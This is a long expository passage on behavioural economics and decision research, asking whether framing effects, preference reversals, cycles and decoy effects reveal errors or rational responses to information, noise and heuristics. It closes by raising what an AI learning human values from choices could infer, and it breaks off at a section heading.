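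Some of the pattern remained even when people understood the riskless tasks. To explain it, Bernheim and colleagues asked 375 people to choose between a plain number and a formula, or between two formulas. When the second option paid more, people chose it 93% of the time if only the first option was a formula, but 84% of the time if only the second was. People seem to avoid an option when they aren't sure they have calculated its value correctly. This caution about their own arithmetic can look like caution about risk, but that doesn't imply that caution about risk is a mistake.

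However, the riskless tasks do not rule out cognitive imprecision in risky choices. In one of the experiments, 82% of people said they had made calculations in the riskless tasks, but only 48% said so for the risky ones. Someone who multiplies 0.8 by $30 doesn't need a rough impression of 80%, but may rely on one when choosing a gamble, where no calculation gives the answer. So the common-ratio effect could still come from imprecise impressions, and none of the three methods would reliably detect them.

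### Is there a rational agent inside?

Even a perfect method would need a standard for judging whether a choice could be improved. Bernheim and colleagues use the person's own goals, and doubt that evidence could ever show those goals to be wrong. If someone knows all the health risks of sugary drinks and still thinks the pleasure is worth it, no further fact will prove them wrong. An observer can show only that the person overlooked or misunderstood something, or failed to pick the option that best met their own goals.

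In *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) object that economists who try to purify preferences treat each person as a rational agent inside a psychological shell. On this view, the inner agent has consistent preferences, which the shell distorts through inattention, bad reasoning or weak will. But psychologists explain choices through processes such as attention and memory, and they have not found a separate process that would produce consistent preferences without interference from the others.

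Infante and colleagues give the example of a cafeteria customer who takes cake when cake comes first in the line and fruit when fruit does. They question the usual view that one of these choices must be an error. A person with full information and perfect reasoning might still want cake more when it is in front of them, and a desire that depends on the display is not illogical. In that case, correcting the customer's beliefs and reasoning would not remove the inconsistency.

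Some claims of bias survive this objection. The example of choosing between $10 and a 50% chance of $22 specified the person's goal, so taking the $10 was worse by that person's own standard. With a real person, an observer sees only the choice, which could come from valuing money linearly but having a distorted impression of the $22, or from having a clear impression and disliking risk. The theory of cognitive imprecision can support a claim of error only if there is evidence besides the choice of what the person wants.

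The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied in 2016 that purification does not require an inner rational agent. An economist can correct particular errors, such as a false belief about what a food contains, without assuming that a complete and consistent ranking lies underneath. Bernheim and colleagues use a similar framework. Their methods only remove choices from the evidence about a person's goals, and those goals need not obey expected utility theory. This answers part of the objection, but it leaves a problem for anyone hoping to learn a utility function, because purification cannot make the remaining choices consistent if they still depend on the order of the food.

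Another reply is to let people judge their own inconsistencies, as Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck did in *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022). They gave people an incentive to say which rules of consistent choice, such as transitivity, they wanted their decisions to follow, then had them choose between lotteries. When people's choices broke a rule they had endorsed, the researchers pointed out the conflict and let them reconsider. Many people wanted to follow the rules, and many changed their choices to fit them.

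This is better evidence of error than a theorist's disapproval, because the people who broke the standard had set it themselves. It also fits the interviews in which Lichtenstein and Slovic persuaded nine of 11 students to give up a preference reversal. But people under pressure to be consistent may form a new preference instead of uncovering an old one, which could also have happened in the market experiments that eliminated reversals.

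Endorsing a rule also does not settle which choice was wrong. Someone who took the sure $3,000 and then the 20% chance of $4,000 can obey expected utility theory by changing either answer, which would make them cautious in both problems or bold in both. Their reason for choosing one change over the other has to come from outside the theory.

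## Do wordings and sets of options carry information that makes a changed choice reasonable?

Under the noise defense, a pair of inconsistent answers contains an error, but under the defense from ecological rationality, there may be no error in either answer. In one version of the second defense, people may learn something from a question's wording or the options on offer, so two questions that an experimenter treats as the same can differ for the person answering. This information can change the person's beliefs, and therefore their choice, without changing their values.

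### What a choice of words reveals

A framing effect is evidence of incoherence only if both wordings leave people with the same information. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, call this condition information equivalence. It holds when a listener can infer nothing relevant to the choice from which wording the speaker used. "80% of patients survive" and "20% of patients die" are logically equivalent, because one is true whenever the other is, but they are information-equivalent only if a speaker's choice between them doesn't depend on anything that matters to the patient.

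Speakers choose between equivalent wordings partly by comparing what they describe with what came before or with the alternatives. In 2003, Craig McKenzie and Jonathan Nelson found that people tended to describe a 4-ounce cup filled to the 2-ounce line as half full if it had been empty, and half empty if it had been full. Speakers were also more likely to quote a treatment's mortality rate when it led to more deaths than other treatments did. In two further experiments, listeners drew the right conclusion, for example that a "half empty" cup had once been full. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to ground beef. A shopper who reads "75% lean" may infer that ground beef is usually less lean, and so has a reason to think better of it than a shopper who reads "25% fat" and may infer that it is usually less fatty.

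A patient can reasonably choose differently when a doctor's wording carries information about the treatment. Suppose that half of all treatments are better than average, and that doctors quote the survival rate for 75% of the better treatments and 40% of the worse ones, and the mortality rate for the rest. By Bayes' rule, a patient who hears the survival rate should put the chance that the treatment is better than average at 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.40), or 65%. A patient who hears the mortality rate should put it at 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.60), or 29%. If patients knew that doctors chose the wording by tossing a coin, both should put it at 50%. Experimenters do assign wordings at random, but participants usually have no reason to suspect it.

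To find out whether such inferences are strong enough to cause framing effects, Sher and McKenzie's research group ran a two-stage experiment. People first read a basketball player's record, described as either shots made or shots missed, and estimated the average player's record. Those who read about shots made guessed a lower average. The researchers then gave each guess, as a background statistic, to another person, who rated a player described in neutral terms. People rated the player higher when their statistic came from someone who had read about shots made. The inference alone was therefore enough to reproduce the framing effect, though favorable words may also work in other ways, such as bringing favorable thoughts to mind.

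A default, the option that takes effect if a person does nothing, can work like a recommendation. In a 2003 online experiment by Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein, 42% of people agreed to be organ donors when they had to opt in, and 82% when they had to opt out. Later experiments found that people who favor organ donation are more likely to make it the default, so people who take the default as advice often interpret it correctly. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2018) conclude that people who design choices should help others decide well instead of using apparent biases to steer them toward a particular outcome.

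### What a set of options reveals

People can also learn from the other options. In one problem, an employer wants a programmer who knows an unusual language. Candidate A has written 10 programs in it, and candidate B has written 70 but has lower grades. People who see both candidates offer B the higher salary, but when each person sees only one candidate, A gets the higher salary. This reversal violates procedure invariance, but few people know whether 70 programs in an unfamiliar language is a lot without another candidate for comparison.

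Sher and McKenzie tested this explanation in 2014 with the same two-stage method. People who saw only A, only B, or both gave very different estimates of how many programs a typical applicant would have written. They then gave these estimates to other people, who always judged a single candidate. The salaries this second group chose reproduced the reversal, so people's beliefs about the applicants were enough to explain it.

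In 2015, Johannes Müller-Trede, Sher and McKenzie showed that the same kind of learning can produce cycles. Suppose a shopper compares air purifiers by price and by a quality rating they have never seen before:

| Purifier | Price | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| X | $100 | 10 |
| Y | $120 | 20 |
| Z | $140 | 30 |

When the shopper sees only two ratings, the gap between them is the best evidence of how much ratings usually vary. So whichever two purifiers the shop displays, the better one looks better by one typical step, which the shopper values at $30. The shopper will pay $20 more for Y than for X, and $20 more for Z than for Y, but not $40 more for Z than for X. These choices form a cycle, even though the shopper always values a typical step at $30. The cycle has the same form as the most common ones that Alós-Ferrer and colleagues found.

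However, the cycle depends on forgetting. A shopper who remembered all three ratings would judge every pair on the same scale and choose consistently. Müller-Trede and colleagues therefore assume that people remember earlier sets of options imperfectly.

An extra option can be informative even to someone who knows the market, if they are unsure how much they value the options. In the attraction effect, an experimenter adds a third option that is clearly worse than A but not clearly worse than B, and more people then choose A. *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* explains this by noise in judgment. People can estimate the overall value of each option only roughly, but they can easily see that A beats the new option on every attribute. That comparison is further evidence that A is good, so a person trying to get the most value should use it. The two defenses work together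 here, because the added option is useful when judgment is noisy.

### Options that predict the future

In nature, the options an animal has now are often a clue to what it will find later. *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (McNamara, Trimmer and Houston, 2014) shows that an animal that gains food as fast as possible can violate transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. This can happen because a food may disappear soon or a better one may return. Independence of irrelevant alternatives is the principle that adding an option should not change how a person or animal ranks the others.

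A simplified example has the same features. A bird finds two foods at once and eats one. It can then eat the other if it is still there, and it will find nothing else that day.

| Food | Energy | Minutes to eat | Minutes until it disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 1 |

When offered A and B, the bird should eat B first. That takes two minutes and A is still there afterwards, so the bird gets 7 units of energy from the two. If it started with A, it would lose B and get only 5. When offered B and C, it should eat C first, because B will still be there afterwards and the total will be 5 units instead of 2. When offered A and C, it will lose whichever food it leaves, so it should take A for 5 units instead of C for 3. The bird therefore chooses B over A, C over B, and A over C.

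If all three foods are present, the best plan is B followed by A. Adding A to B and C switches the bird's first choice from C to B, which violates the independence principle, even though the bird consistently tries to get as much energy as it can.

Related models use other features of the environment. Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), in *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization*, show that an option an animal doesn't choose can affect its decision by acting as insurance against a run of bad luck. Trimmer (2013), in *Optimal behaviour can violate the principle of regularity*, models a predator choosing which herd to attack. A herd it never attacks can affect its choice between two others. A human example comes from the University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection*. A small property developer renovates one house at a time, and some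 houses take longer than others. The developer might prefer house B to house A when only those two are for sale, but buy A when a third house is also for sale.

These models prove that such choices can be optimal, not that any particular animal or person makes them for that reason. The cycles in the 2014 model arise for some food values and some probabilities of food appearing or vanishing, according to Nature News' *Why 'irrational' choices can be rational* (2014). In that article, the behavioral ecologist Tanya Latty suggests that animals look irrational in experiments partly because they evolved to decide whether to eat one item or keep looking, and rarely face several options at once. That would explain the behavior but wouldn't make it the best choice in the experiment.

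Experiments with animals support both sides. Unlike people, animals have to learn about the options by trying them, so an extra option can change how well fed they are as well as what they can choose. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* describes experiments in which adding an inferior option changed starlings' choices, but only when the birds' hunger also differed. In the worm *C. elegans*, *Bounded rationality in C. elegans is explained by circuit-specific normalization* traces violations of independence to a third odor that interferes with the worm's ability to sense the odor it prefers, without giving it any useful information.

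### Which inconsistencies remain?

If people change their choices because a cue is informative, the effect should disappear when they can see that the cue is random. In a 2003 experiment, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked 55 business students whether they would buy various products at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay. Those with numbers above the median offered 57% to 107% more, depending on the product, than those with numbers below it. A social security number contains no information about the value of the products, so this pattern is hard to defend as learning. The effect may also be less general than the 2003 experiment suggested, because Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis found only weak effects in similar experiments in 2012.

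Another test is to give the same person both versions. Kahneman and Tversky reported in 1984 that framing effects persisted even when people answered both versions within a few minutes. People who noticed the conflict were typically puzzled. After rereading the problems, they still wanted the sure option when the wording was about lives saved and the gamble when it was about lives lost, yet they also wanted to be consistent. Someone who had drawn different conclusions from the two descriptions would have no reason to be puzzled and could explain what they had learned from each.

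Researchers dispute whether the two versions of the disease problem give people the same information. "200 people will be saved" doesn't mention the other 400, and a reader might take it to mean at least 200. The sure program would then be better than the gamble, which saves 200 on average. Likewise, "400 people will die" might be taken to mean at least 400, which would make the sure program worse. David Mandel reported in 2014 that the framing effect vanished when he made clear that the numbers were exact. But researchers writing on Data Colada added the word "exactly" and found that the effect persisted.

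The information defense is weakest for gambles with stated odds and prizes. In the preference-reversal experiments and the Allais problems, participants know what each gamble pays and how often, so they can infer little more from the question or the other gamble. Preference reversals also persisted when participants were reminded of their earlier answers, and the students in Tversky's experiment saw each pair so often that they had little left to learn about the range of gambles. The defense works best when people face an unfamiliar attribute or listen to a speaker who knows more than they do.

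### If every difference counts, every choice is coherent

In Nature News, the economist Herbert Gintis objects that the animal models show nothing anomalous, because there are really more than three options. In the bird example, the real options are meals such as "B, then A", and the bird ranks them consistently by energy. This describes the bird well, but redescribing the options in this way can make any set of choices look consistent.

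Suppose a person chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. If we treat "A when offered with B" and "A when offered with C" as different options, and do the same for B and C, there are six options, and each appears in only one pair. A ranking that puts the three chosen options above the three rejected ones fits the person's choices. Some ranking of the six options would fit any other answers too, so this approach rules out nothing, whereas ranking A, B and C rules out the two cyclical patterns of answers. It also predicts nothing, since we can't infer how someone will rank A when offered with C from how they rank A when offered with B.

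The same method works for choices over time. The LessWrong post *a confusion about preference orderings* considers an agent that is content to move from A to B to C and back to A forever. If the agent's preferences are over complete histories of the world, it likes that history, and its preferences need not contain a cycle. *Intransitive Choices* (1996) accepts that redescribing the options may remove many violations of transitivity, but instead models the context of the choice explicitly.

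The experiments on information avoid this problem because they don't invent a new option to explain each inconsistency. The researchers measured what people believed after seeing a certain wording or set of options, then tested whether those beliefs would produce the same preferences in someone else, which might not have happened.

If the wording or the set of options doesn't change what a person believes, a defender of the changed choice needs another rule for deciding which descriptions of the outcomes to allow. The usual rule, from the philosopher John Broome's *Weighing Goods* (1991), is that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Broome's example is Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to climbing mountains, because climbing frightens him, and staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he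 prefers climbing to staying at home, because staying at home would be cowardly. His preferences are consistent if staying at home after refusing to climb counts as a different and worse outcome than staying at home after refusing to visit Rome. Under Broome's rule, it does only if it is rational to care about the cowardice.

Answering that question requires a judgment of value. We can't answer it by checking whether Maurice's choices are consistent, because whether they are consistent depends on the answer. The judgment is easy for the two versions of the disease problem, because few people would say that the wording of a report gives them a reason to care more about the same deaths.

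The common-ratio effect is harder to judge. A person who turns down a sure $3,000 and then wins nothing may feel regret, while someone who wins nothing after choosing a 20% chance of $4,000 over a 25% chance of $3,000 probably would have won nothing anyway. If regret is a good reason to treat these two outcomes as different, a person can take the sure $3,000 in one problem and the 20% chance of $4,000 in the other without violating expected utility theory. If a sensible person would ignore the regret, the same choices are incoherent.

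## Are incoherent rules of thumb good enough, or even best, where people use them?

Another version of the defense from ecological rationality does not depend on people learning anything from the question. People often choose by a heuristic, a simple rule that ignores some of the available information. Such a rule can produce inconsistent choices, but on this view people are right to use it if it serves them well in the situations they face. Gerd Gigerenzer, Ralph Hertwig, Peter Todd and their colleagues have developed this position since the 1990s.

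*How Bad Is Incoherence?* (Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, 2016) sets out how to apply this standard. Researchers identify a person's goal and the rules the person could use to reach it, then study the environment to find out when one rule works better than another. A rule may therefore pass in one environment and fail in another. Coherent beliefs don't guarantee good decisions. Someone who gives a 99% chance that HIV does not cause AIDS and a 1% chance that it does is coherent, but acting on those beliefs would be disastrous. Someone who gives a 1% chance that it does not and a 99.9% chance that it does is incoherent, because the chances add up to 100.9%, but would make far better medical decisions.

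### Why a simple rule can predict better than a complex one

Ignoring information seems bound to make predictions worse, but it can improve them when data are scarce. Statisticians split the expected squared error of an estimate into two parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the gap between the average estimate and the truth. Variance measures how much the estimate changes from one sample of data to another.

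Suppose the true average of some quantity is 10, and single observations vary around it with a standard deviation of 4. One person averages n observations, which gives an unbiased estimate with a variance of 16/n. Another always guesses 9, which has a bias of 1 and no variance. With four observations, the first person's expected squared error is 4 and the second's is 1. With 100 observations, the first person's falls to 0.16 while the second's stays at 1. The two methods tie at 16 observations.

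Heuristics can gain in the same way. In 1999, Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein tested a heuristic called take-the-best on 20 real data sets. The task was to say which of two things scored higher on some measure, such as which of two high schools had the higher dropout rate. A person using take-the-best goes through the clues from most to least reliable and decides by the first one on which the schools differ. They compared it with multiple regression, a standard statistical technique that gives every clue a weight estimated from the data.

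When both methods used all the data, regression was right in 77% of comparisons and take-the-best in 75%. When the researchers set up the methods on half of the data and tested them on the other half, regression fell to 68% and take-the-best only to 71%. Regression fell further because it had fitted chance patterns in the first half that did not recur in the second. Take-the-best used an average of 2.4 clues per comparison, and regression used 7.7.

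This is better evidence for simple rules than for incoherent ones. If every clue has a yes-or-no answer and the order of the clues is fixed, take-the-best ranks schools the way a dictionary ranks words, so it cannot produce a cycle. Arkes and colleagues also cite a 2013 study of 51 environments by Özgür Şimşek, in which at least one of three conditions held in 90% to 97% of comparisons. Under any of these conditions, a rule that takes clues one at a time gives the same answer as a weighted sum of all the clues. A weighted sum is always transitive, so the simple rule does well here without being incoherent. Cycles arise when a person also ignores small differences, as in the threshold rule that Tversky proposed for his gambles.

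### What is the right answer for a preference?

Researchers can score each method against a school's actual dropout rate, but there is no right answer to a choice between $3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of $4,000. Polonioli (2015), in *The uses and abuses of the coherence–correspondence distinction*, reports the view that researchers can test inferences for both consistency and accuracy, but preferences only for consistency, because a preference can't be true or false. Polonioli suggests that other standards could apply to preferences, such as whether they help an organism survive and reproduce, or help a person achieve a goal.

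Each of these standards has a drawback. Few people choose a job or a vacation to maximize their number of descendants. Money is easy to count, but a person may reasonably give up some expected money for safety. A person's own goals are the most natural standard, but most choices involve several goals. To score such a choice, a researcher has to know how much the person cares about each goal, which is most of what a preference is.

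In *The rationality wars*, Gigerenzer (2024) criticizes economists for fitting utility functions to past choices without testing them on new ones, and he quotes a 2014 review that rated the functions' power to predict new choices "poor-to-nonexistent". A heuristic that predicted better would describe people better, but that wouldn't show that people who use it choose well.

### Does incoherence cost people money?

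The usual argument that incoherence is harmful is the money pump, which works on preference cycles as well as preference reversals. Suppose a person owns A and prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. They would pay $1 to swap A for C, another $1 to swap C for B, and another $1 to swap B for A. They would then own A again and be $3 poorer, and a trader could repeat the swaps.

A real person might see where the trades are leading and refuse the first one, or notice the loss and stop. In 2000, the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz designed a series of offers that would exploit even someone who looks ahead. This shows that a clever enough trader could exploit a person with cyclical preferences, but not that any trader does.

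Arkes and colleagues searched the research literature for people who had actually suffered:

| Kind of incoherence | Publications found | Evidence of costs |
|---|---|---|
| Cycles | 107 | No case of repeated exploitation |
| Preference reversals | 1,036 | Four studies tested for costs |
| Adding an option reverses a choice | 200 | None |
| Framing effects | Hundreds | A few negotiation studies in which framing could affect course grades |

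They also asked the roughly 1,000 researchers on a professional mailing list for examples. They received ten suggested studies and thought only one deserved a closer look.

In the four studies of preference reversal, the experimenters traded with participants so that anyone who reversed lost money. In one, by Cherry and colleagues in 2003, the reversal rate started at 33%, fell by half after three rounds and was below 5% after nine. In another, from 2007, all but two of 54 participants had stopped reversing after three rounds. In a 1990 experiment by Chu and Chu, the number of reversals fell from 55 to one after three trades. In the fourth study, reversals did not become rarer, but the average loss from each one fell by 39%. Arkes and colleagues conclude that people quickly learn to avoid the costs.

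These results support the defense less than they seem to. They show that reversals cost people money once someone sets out to exploit them, and that people who lose money this way change their answers. When no one exploits them, reversals can last. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden found in 2010 that reversals were as common at the end of six rounds with real money as at the start. In 2009, Braga, Humphrey and Starmer found that experience of a market eliminated the usual reversals but made the opposite kind more common. The market apparently changed how people priced the bets without making their answers consistent.

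Arkes and colleagues accept that the lack of evidence that incoherence does harm doesn't show that it does none, because few researchers have looked. Incoherence can also do harm in ways other than a money pump. They describe an experiment in which 27 judges and other legal professionals and 127 law students read case files where the only evidence against the defendant was a DNA match. When the files gave the accuracy of the test as probabilities, 45% of the professionals and 55% of the students found the defendant guilty. When the files gave the same information as numbers of people, 32% and 33% did.

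Arkes and colleagues use this case to argue that courts should present evidence in a consistent way. But it is also an example of a framing effect that harms the defendant. The mistake is clear because the question had a correct answer, a probability that 13% of the professionals worked out from the first version and 68% from the second.

Some evidence suggests that coherence does little good. Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer asked 125 academics, nearly all economists, for several estimates about prostate cancer screening. The coherence of a person's estimates was uncorrelated with their accuracy. In a 2011 experiment with more than 800 people, those who violated expected utility theory and consistency over time earned more on average than the others, even after the researchers controlled for attitudes to risk. A single experiment can't show that incoherence caused the higher earnings, and average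 earnings are a poor measure for people who willingly accept lower average earnings for less risk.

### Good rules that lead to inconsistent choices

Arkes and colleagues also argue that a sensible rule can make a person's choices inconsistent. In an example adapted from the economist Amartya Sen, a polite dinner guest takes nothing when the fruit basket reaches him with one apple left, but takes an apple when there are two. The second apple reverses his choice between an apple and nothing, even though he follows the same rule both times, never taking the last piece.

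Houston and colleagues' model of foraging animals gives a second example. An animal starves when its energy reserves reach zero and can store at most 40 units. If its reserves are between 15 and 38 units, the choices among three feeding places that give it the best chance of survival form a cycle. Above 38 units, the best choices are transitive.

In both cases, the inconsistent choices have a consistent basis. The animal pursues survival, and its best choice depends on its reserves and on what it may meet later. The guest's preferences are coherent if taking the last apple counts as a different outcome from taking one of two. Broome's rule allows that distinction if politeness is a good reason for choosing.

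In *Peacemaking among inconsistent rationalities?*, Berg and Gigerenzer (2006) give an example of inconsistency that comes from saving effort. A shopper prefers a to b and b to c but has no time to read a long catalog, so they compare only the first and last items and buy the better one. If the catalog begins with c and ends with b, the shopper buys b, even though a is on the second page. If it begins with a and ends with c, the shopper buys a, even though b is available. These choices imply that the shopper prefers b to a and also a to b.

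The shortcut may still be a good one. If the catalog is in random order, the better of two items will on average beat about two thirds of the others. The best of four will beat about four fifths, and each further item adds less. At some point, the likely improvement isn't worth the shopper's time. But the shortcut works only because the shopper has a consistent ranking of the items, so this example is a defense of incoherent choices, not of incoherent values.

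Arkes and colleagues add that people often cannot be fully coherent. A person who holds 20 beliefs about each of 150 acquaintances has 3,000 beliefs, which form 4,498,500 pairs. Checking one pair a second would take about 156 eight-hour days. Arkes and colleagues say it would take more than six years, which is too high by a factor of about ten. Checking a whole network of probabilities is even harder, because no known method stays fast as the network grows.

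However, a person can be coherent without checking. Someone who always buys the cheapest item will choose transitively from a million items without comparing every pair. Incoherence is easier to forgive because checking is hard, but that doesn't make an incoherent choice better than a coherent one.

People's goals can also conflict. A Virginia physician named Merenstein discussed prostate screening with a patient, who decided against the test and later died of prostate cancer. The family sued, and a court held Merenstein's residency program liable for $1 million. Merenstein then began recommending the test to every male patient, against what he took to be the best medical evidence. Arkes and colleagues conclude that a person with conflicting goals cannot be consistent on all of them. But that person's preferences are still coherent if they trade one goal against another at a steady rate,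 and become incoherent only if the rate changes from one choice to the next without a reason.

Gigerenzer (2019), in *Axiomatic rationality and ecological rationality*, limits the authority of consistency rules to what the statistician Leonard Savage called small worlds, where a person knows every possible future and every consequence of each action. This excludes chess, which has too many possible games, and planning a picnic, where anything might happen. It includes a gamble with stated odds and prizes, though Gigerenzer leaves open whether the rules bind people even there. Most experiments on cycles, reversals and the Allais pattern use such gambles, so a defender can't excuse the answers by pointing to uncertainty about the future, and has to argue instead that people bring to the laboratory a rule that works elsewhere.

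### The priority heuristic

In 2006, Eduard Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig proposed a specific rule for gambles, the priority heuristic. If neither gamble can lose money, the person goes through up to three steps:

1. Compare the lowest amounts that the gambles can pay. If they differ by at least a tenth of the largest prize, take the gamble with the higher minimum.
2. Otherwise, compare the chances of getting the minimum. If they differ by at least 10 percentage points, take the gamble with the smaller chance.
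3. Otherwise, take the gamble with the larger top prize.

In one of Kahneman and Tversky's problems, the choice is between $3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of $4,000. The minimums, $3,000 and $0, differ by far more than a tenth of $4,000, so the person stops at the first step and takes the sure $3,000. In the second problem, the choice is between a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000. Both minimums are $0, so the person goes on to the second step. The chances of winning nothing, 75% and 80%, differ by only 5 points, so the person goes on to the third step and takes the gamble with the $4,000 prize. The heuristic produces the choice most people made in each problem, without any utility function or weighting of probabilities.

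The heuristic also produces a cycle in Tversky's gambles. All five have a minimum of $0, so the first step never settles the choice, and the 10-point threshold at the second step falls between 2/24 and 3/24. The heuristic therefore gives the same choices as Tversky's threshold rule with a threshold of 2/24, and so the same cycle.

Brandstätter and colleagues reported that the heuristic predicted the majority's choice in 87% of 260 problems from four earlier datasets, more than cumulative prospect theory or any other theory they tested. They limited the heuristic to difficult choices, where one gamble's expected value is no more than about twice the other's.

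The experiment that Birnbaum reported against Tversky's threshold rule also contradicts the heuristic, even within that limit. The two gambles had minimums of $3.25 and $1.25, which differ by more than a tenth of the largest prize, $7.25. The heuristic therefore predicts that people stop there and choose the gamble with the higher minimum, without looking at the probabilities. Yet nearly everyone chose the other gamble when each had a 95% chance of paying its larger amount. The expected values were then $4.20 and $6.95, a ratio of about 1.7, so this is one of the difficult choices that the heuristic is supposed to cover. People had clearly taken the probabilities into account.

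In 2008, Eric Johnson, Michael Schulte-Mecklenbeck and Martijn Willemsen tested whether people go through the heuristic's steps by recording which pieces of information they looked at and in what order. People often moved between a prize and its probability, as they would if they were combining the two, whereas the heuristic compares one gamble's minimum with the other's.

Even if the heuristic accurately described people's choices, that would not show that it serves them well. Offered $2,000 for certain or a 95% chance of $4,000, someone who uses it takes the $2,000, although the gamble is worth $3,800 on average. That may suit a person who badly needs $2,000, but the heuristic leads to the same choice for everyone else.

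### How ignoring evidence can reduce errors

A different argument, from resource rationality, is that people have limited time, attention and computing power, so the best way for them to pursue a goal may be to follow a rule that produces incoherent choices.

Tsetsos, Moran and colleagues (2016), in *Economic irrationality is optimal during noisy decision making*, studied a process they call selective integration. A person who compares two options piece by piece gives less weight to whichever option is worse on the current piece. Suppose that three options each have three qualities, scored in points:

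| Option | First quality | Second quality | Third quality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 |

If the person counts the lower of two options' scores on each quality at half its value, B beats A by 5.5 to 4.5, because B scores higher on two of the three qualities. C beats B and A beats C for the same reason, so the person chooses in a cycle even though the three options are equally good. In this example, the person loses nothing unless somebody charges for the swaps.

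The benefit appears when one option is better and noise disturbs the comparison after the person has added up the scores. Suppose X scores 6, 4 and 6, while Y scores 5, 5 and 4, so X is better, 16 to 14. If the late noise has a standard deviation of 4 points, a person who compares the true totals picks X 69% of the time. If the person halves the lower score in each pair, the totals become 14 and 9.5. The gap grows from 2 points to 4.5 but the noise stays the same, so the person picks X 87% of the time.

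The rule can also pick the worse option. If X scores 8, 4 and 4 on three qualities and Y scores 5 on each, X is better by 16 to 15, but halving the lower score on each quality puts Y ahead by 12.5 to 12. A person without late noise should therefore add up the scores. A person with late noise gains from selective integration if the better option usually wins most of the separate comparisons.

In three experiments, Tsetsos and colleagues found that people used selective integration, and that those with more late noise relied on it more. In a fourth, with options of equal value arranged in a circle like A, B and C, people's choices significantly violated weak stochastic transitivity, as the theory predicts. According to the University of Oxford, the team used computer simulations to show that the bias increases earnings when the decision process is noisy. So the evidence that it increases earnings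 comes from a model of how people decide, not from the experiments.

In *Sources of imprecision in integrated value comparisons* (June 2026), Mezzadri and Woodford tested piece-by-piece comparison more directly. They showed 112 participants seven pairs of numbers in quick succession, then asked which side had the higher average. Every condition used the same numbers and changed only how they were paired. People were most accurate when the two numbers in each pair were close in size. If they had worked out a value for each side separately, the pairing would have made no difference. Some people's errors came mainly from distorted comparisons and others' from noise that depended on the size of the differences, and models with both mechanisms fitted best. Selective integration is therefore probably only part of the explanation. Since the task had a right answer, the effect of the pairing can't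 reflect a taste for one kind of option.

### Decoys and noisy calculation

*Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* applies the same approach to the attraction effect, in which adding an inferior option makes people more likely to choose the option that beats it. In experiments by Douglas Wedell, people chose between an 83% chance of $12 and a 67% chance of $15, each worth about $10, and a third gamble that served as a decoy. The decoy was sometimes a 78% chance of $10, which is a lower chance of a smaller prize than the first gamble, and sometimes a 62% chance of $13, which is similarly worse than the second. In about 20% of cases, people chose the first gamble with the first decoy and the second gamble with the second decoy.

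Andrew Howes and colleagues assume that a person combines a rough calculation of each gamble's expected value with comparisons of separate features, such as which gamble has the higher chance of winning.

Suppose a person knows nothing about A, B and a decoy D except that B is better than D. The three options can be ranked in six ways, all equally likely at first. B is better than D in three of them: B, A, D; B, D, A; and A, B, D. B is also better than A in two of those three, so knowing that B is better than D raises the chance that B is better than A from one half to two thirds.

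With no noise in the calculation, the model produces no reversals, because the person already knows which gamble is worth more. As the noise grows, reversals become more common, and a person who uses the comparisons earns more than one who relies on the calculation alone. Howes and colleagues adjusted three quantities to fit Wedell's data and matched the rates of reversal with an average error of 1.2 percentage points. The model also correctly predicted that a decoy placed evenly between the two gambles would have no effect.

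The model did worse with phantom decoys, which are unavailable options that are better than one of the available ones. It predicts that a phantom makes people avoid the option it beats. One experiment with gambles found this, but experiments with consumer products mostly found the opposite. In one of them, 79 of 262 people reliably moved toward the option the phantom beat, 27 moved away from it, and the rest showed no clear pattern.

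The calculation with six orders also assumes that D is drawn at random from the same range of options as A and B. But a seller who wants to sell B can always find something slightly worse to put beside it. The shopper would then see B beat D whether or not B was better than A, so the chance that B is better would stay at one half. Favoring the option that beats a decoy may therefore help shoppers overall but still lose them money in a store where the seller has chosen the decoy.

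### Do these accounts need an underlying utility?

The resource-rational accounts still assume that the person is trying to maximize a definite quantity, which is expected value in the decoy model and the total of the scores in selective integration. Howes and colleagues therefore say that the reversals reveal no change in preferences. The incoherence comes from the limits on the person's calculations, and it should fade as those limits ease.

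The ecological account needs a goal for judging success, but it does not need people to assign a numerical value to each option. The priority heuristic consists of three comparisons in a fixed order and two thresholds. More careful thinking would not remove the cycle in choices among Tversky's gambles, because the rule's thresholds produce it. People who use the rule may have no underlying ranking that their choices approximate.

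Experiments that change how precisely people can calculate should help to tell the two accounts apart, but the results may be hard to interpret. Decoy effects shrink under time pressure, although one might expect them to grow because people in a hurry calculate more roughly. Howes and colleagues explain this by assuming that haste also makes comparisons between features less reliable. With that assumption their model fits the data well, but with a different one it could have fitted the opposite result.

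People may also combine the two. *Noise and Bias*, a 2026 seminar paper, models decision makers who sometimes maximize value imprecisely and sometimes take a simpler shortcut, and reports two experiments that support the model's predictions. Some of such a person's inconsistent answers would be failed attempts to follow a utility function, while others would come from a shortcut that doesn't use one.

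## What could a learner recover about values if each defense were right?

The shopper who compares only the first and last items in a catalog has a ranking that explains the purchases, while someone who follows the priority heuristic may have no ranking at all. An AI system learning from these two people would have only their choices as data. Whether it could work out what either of them values depends on what its developers know or assume about how people's values lead to their choices.

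### Any values can explain any behavior

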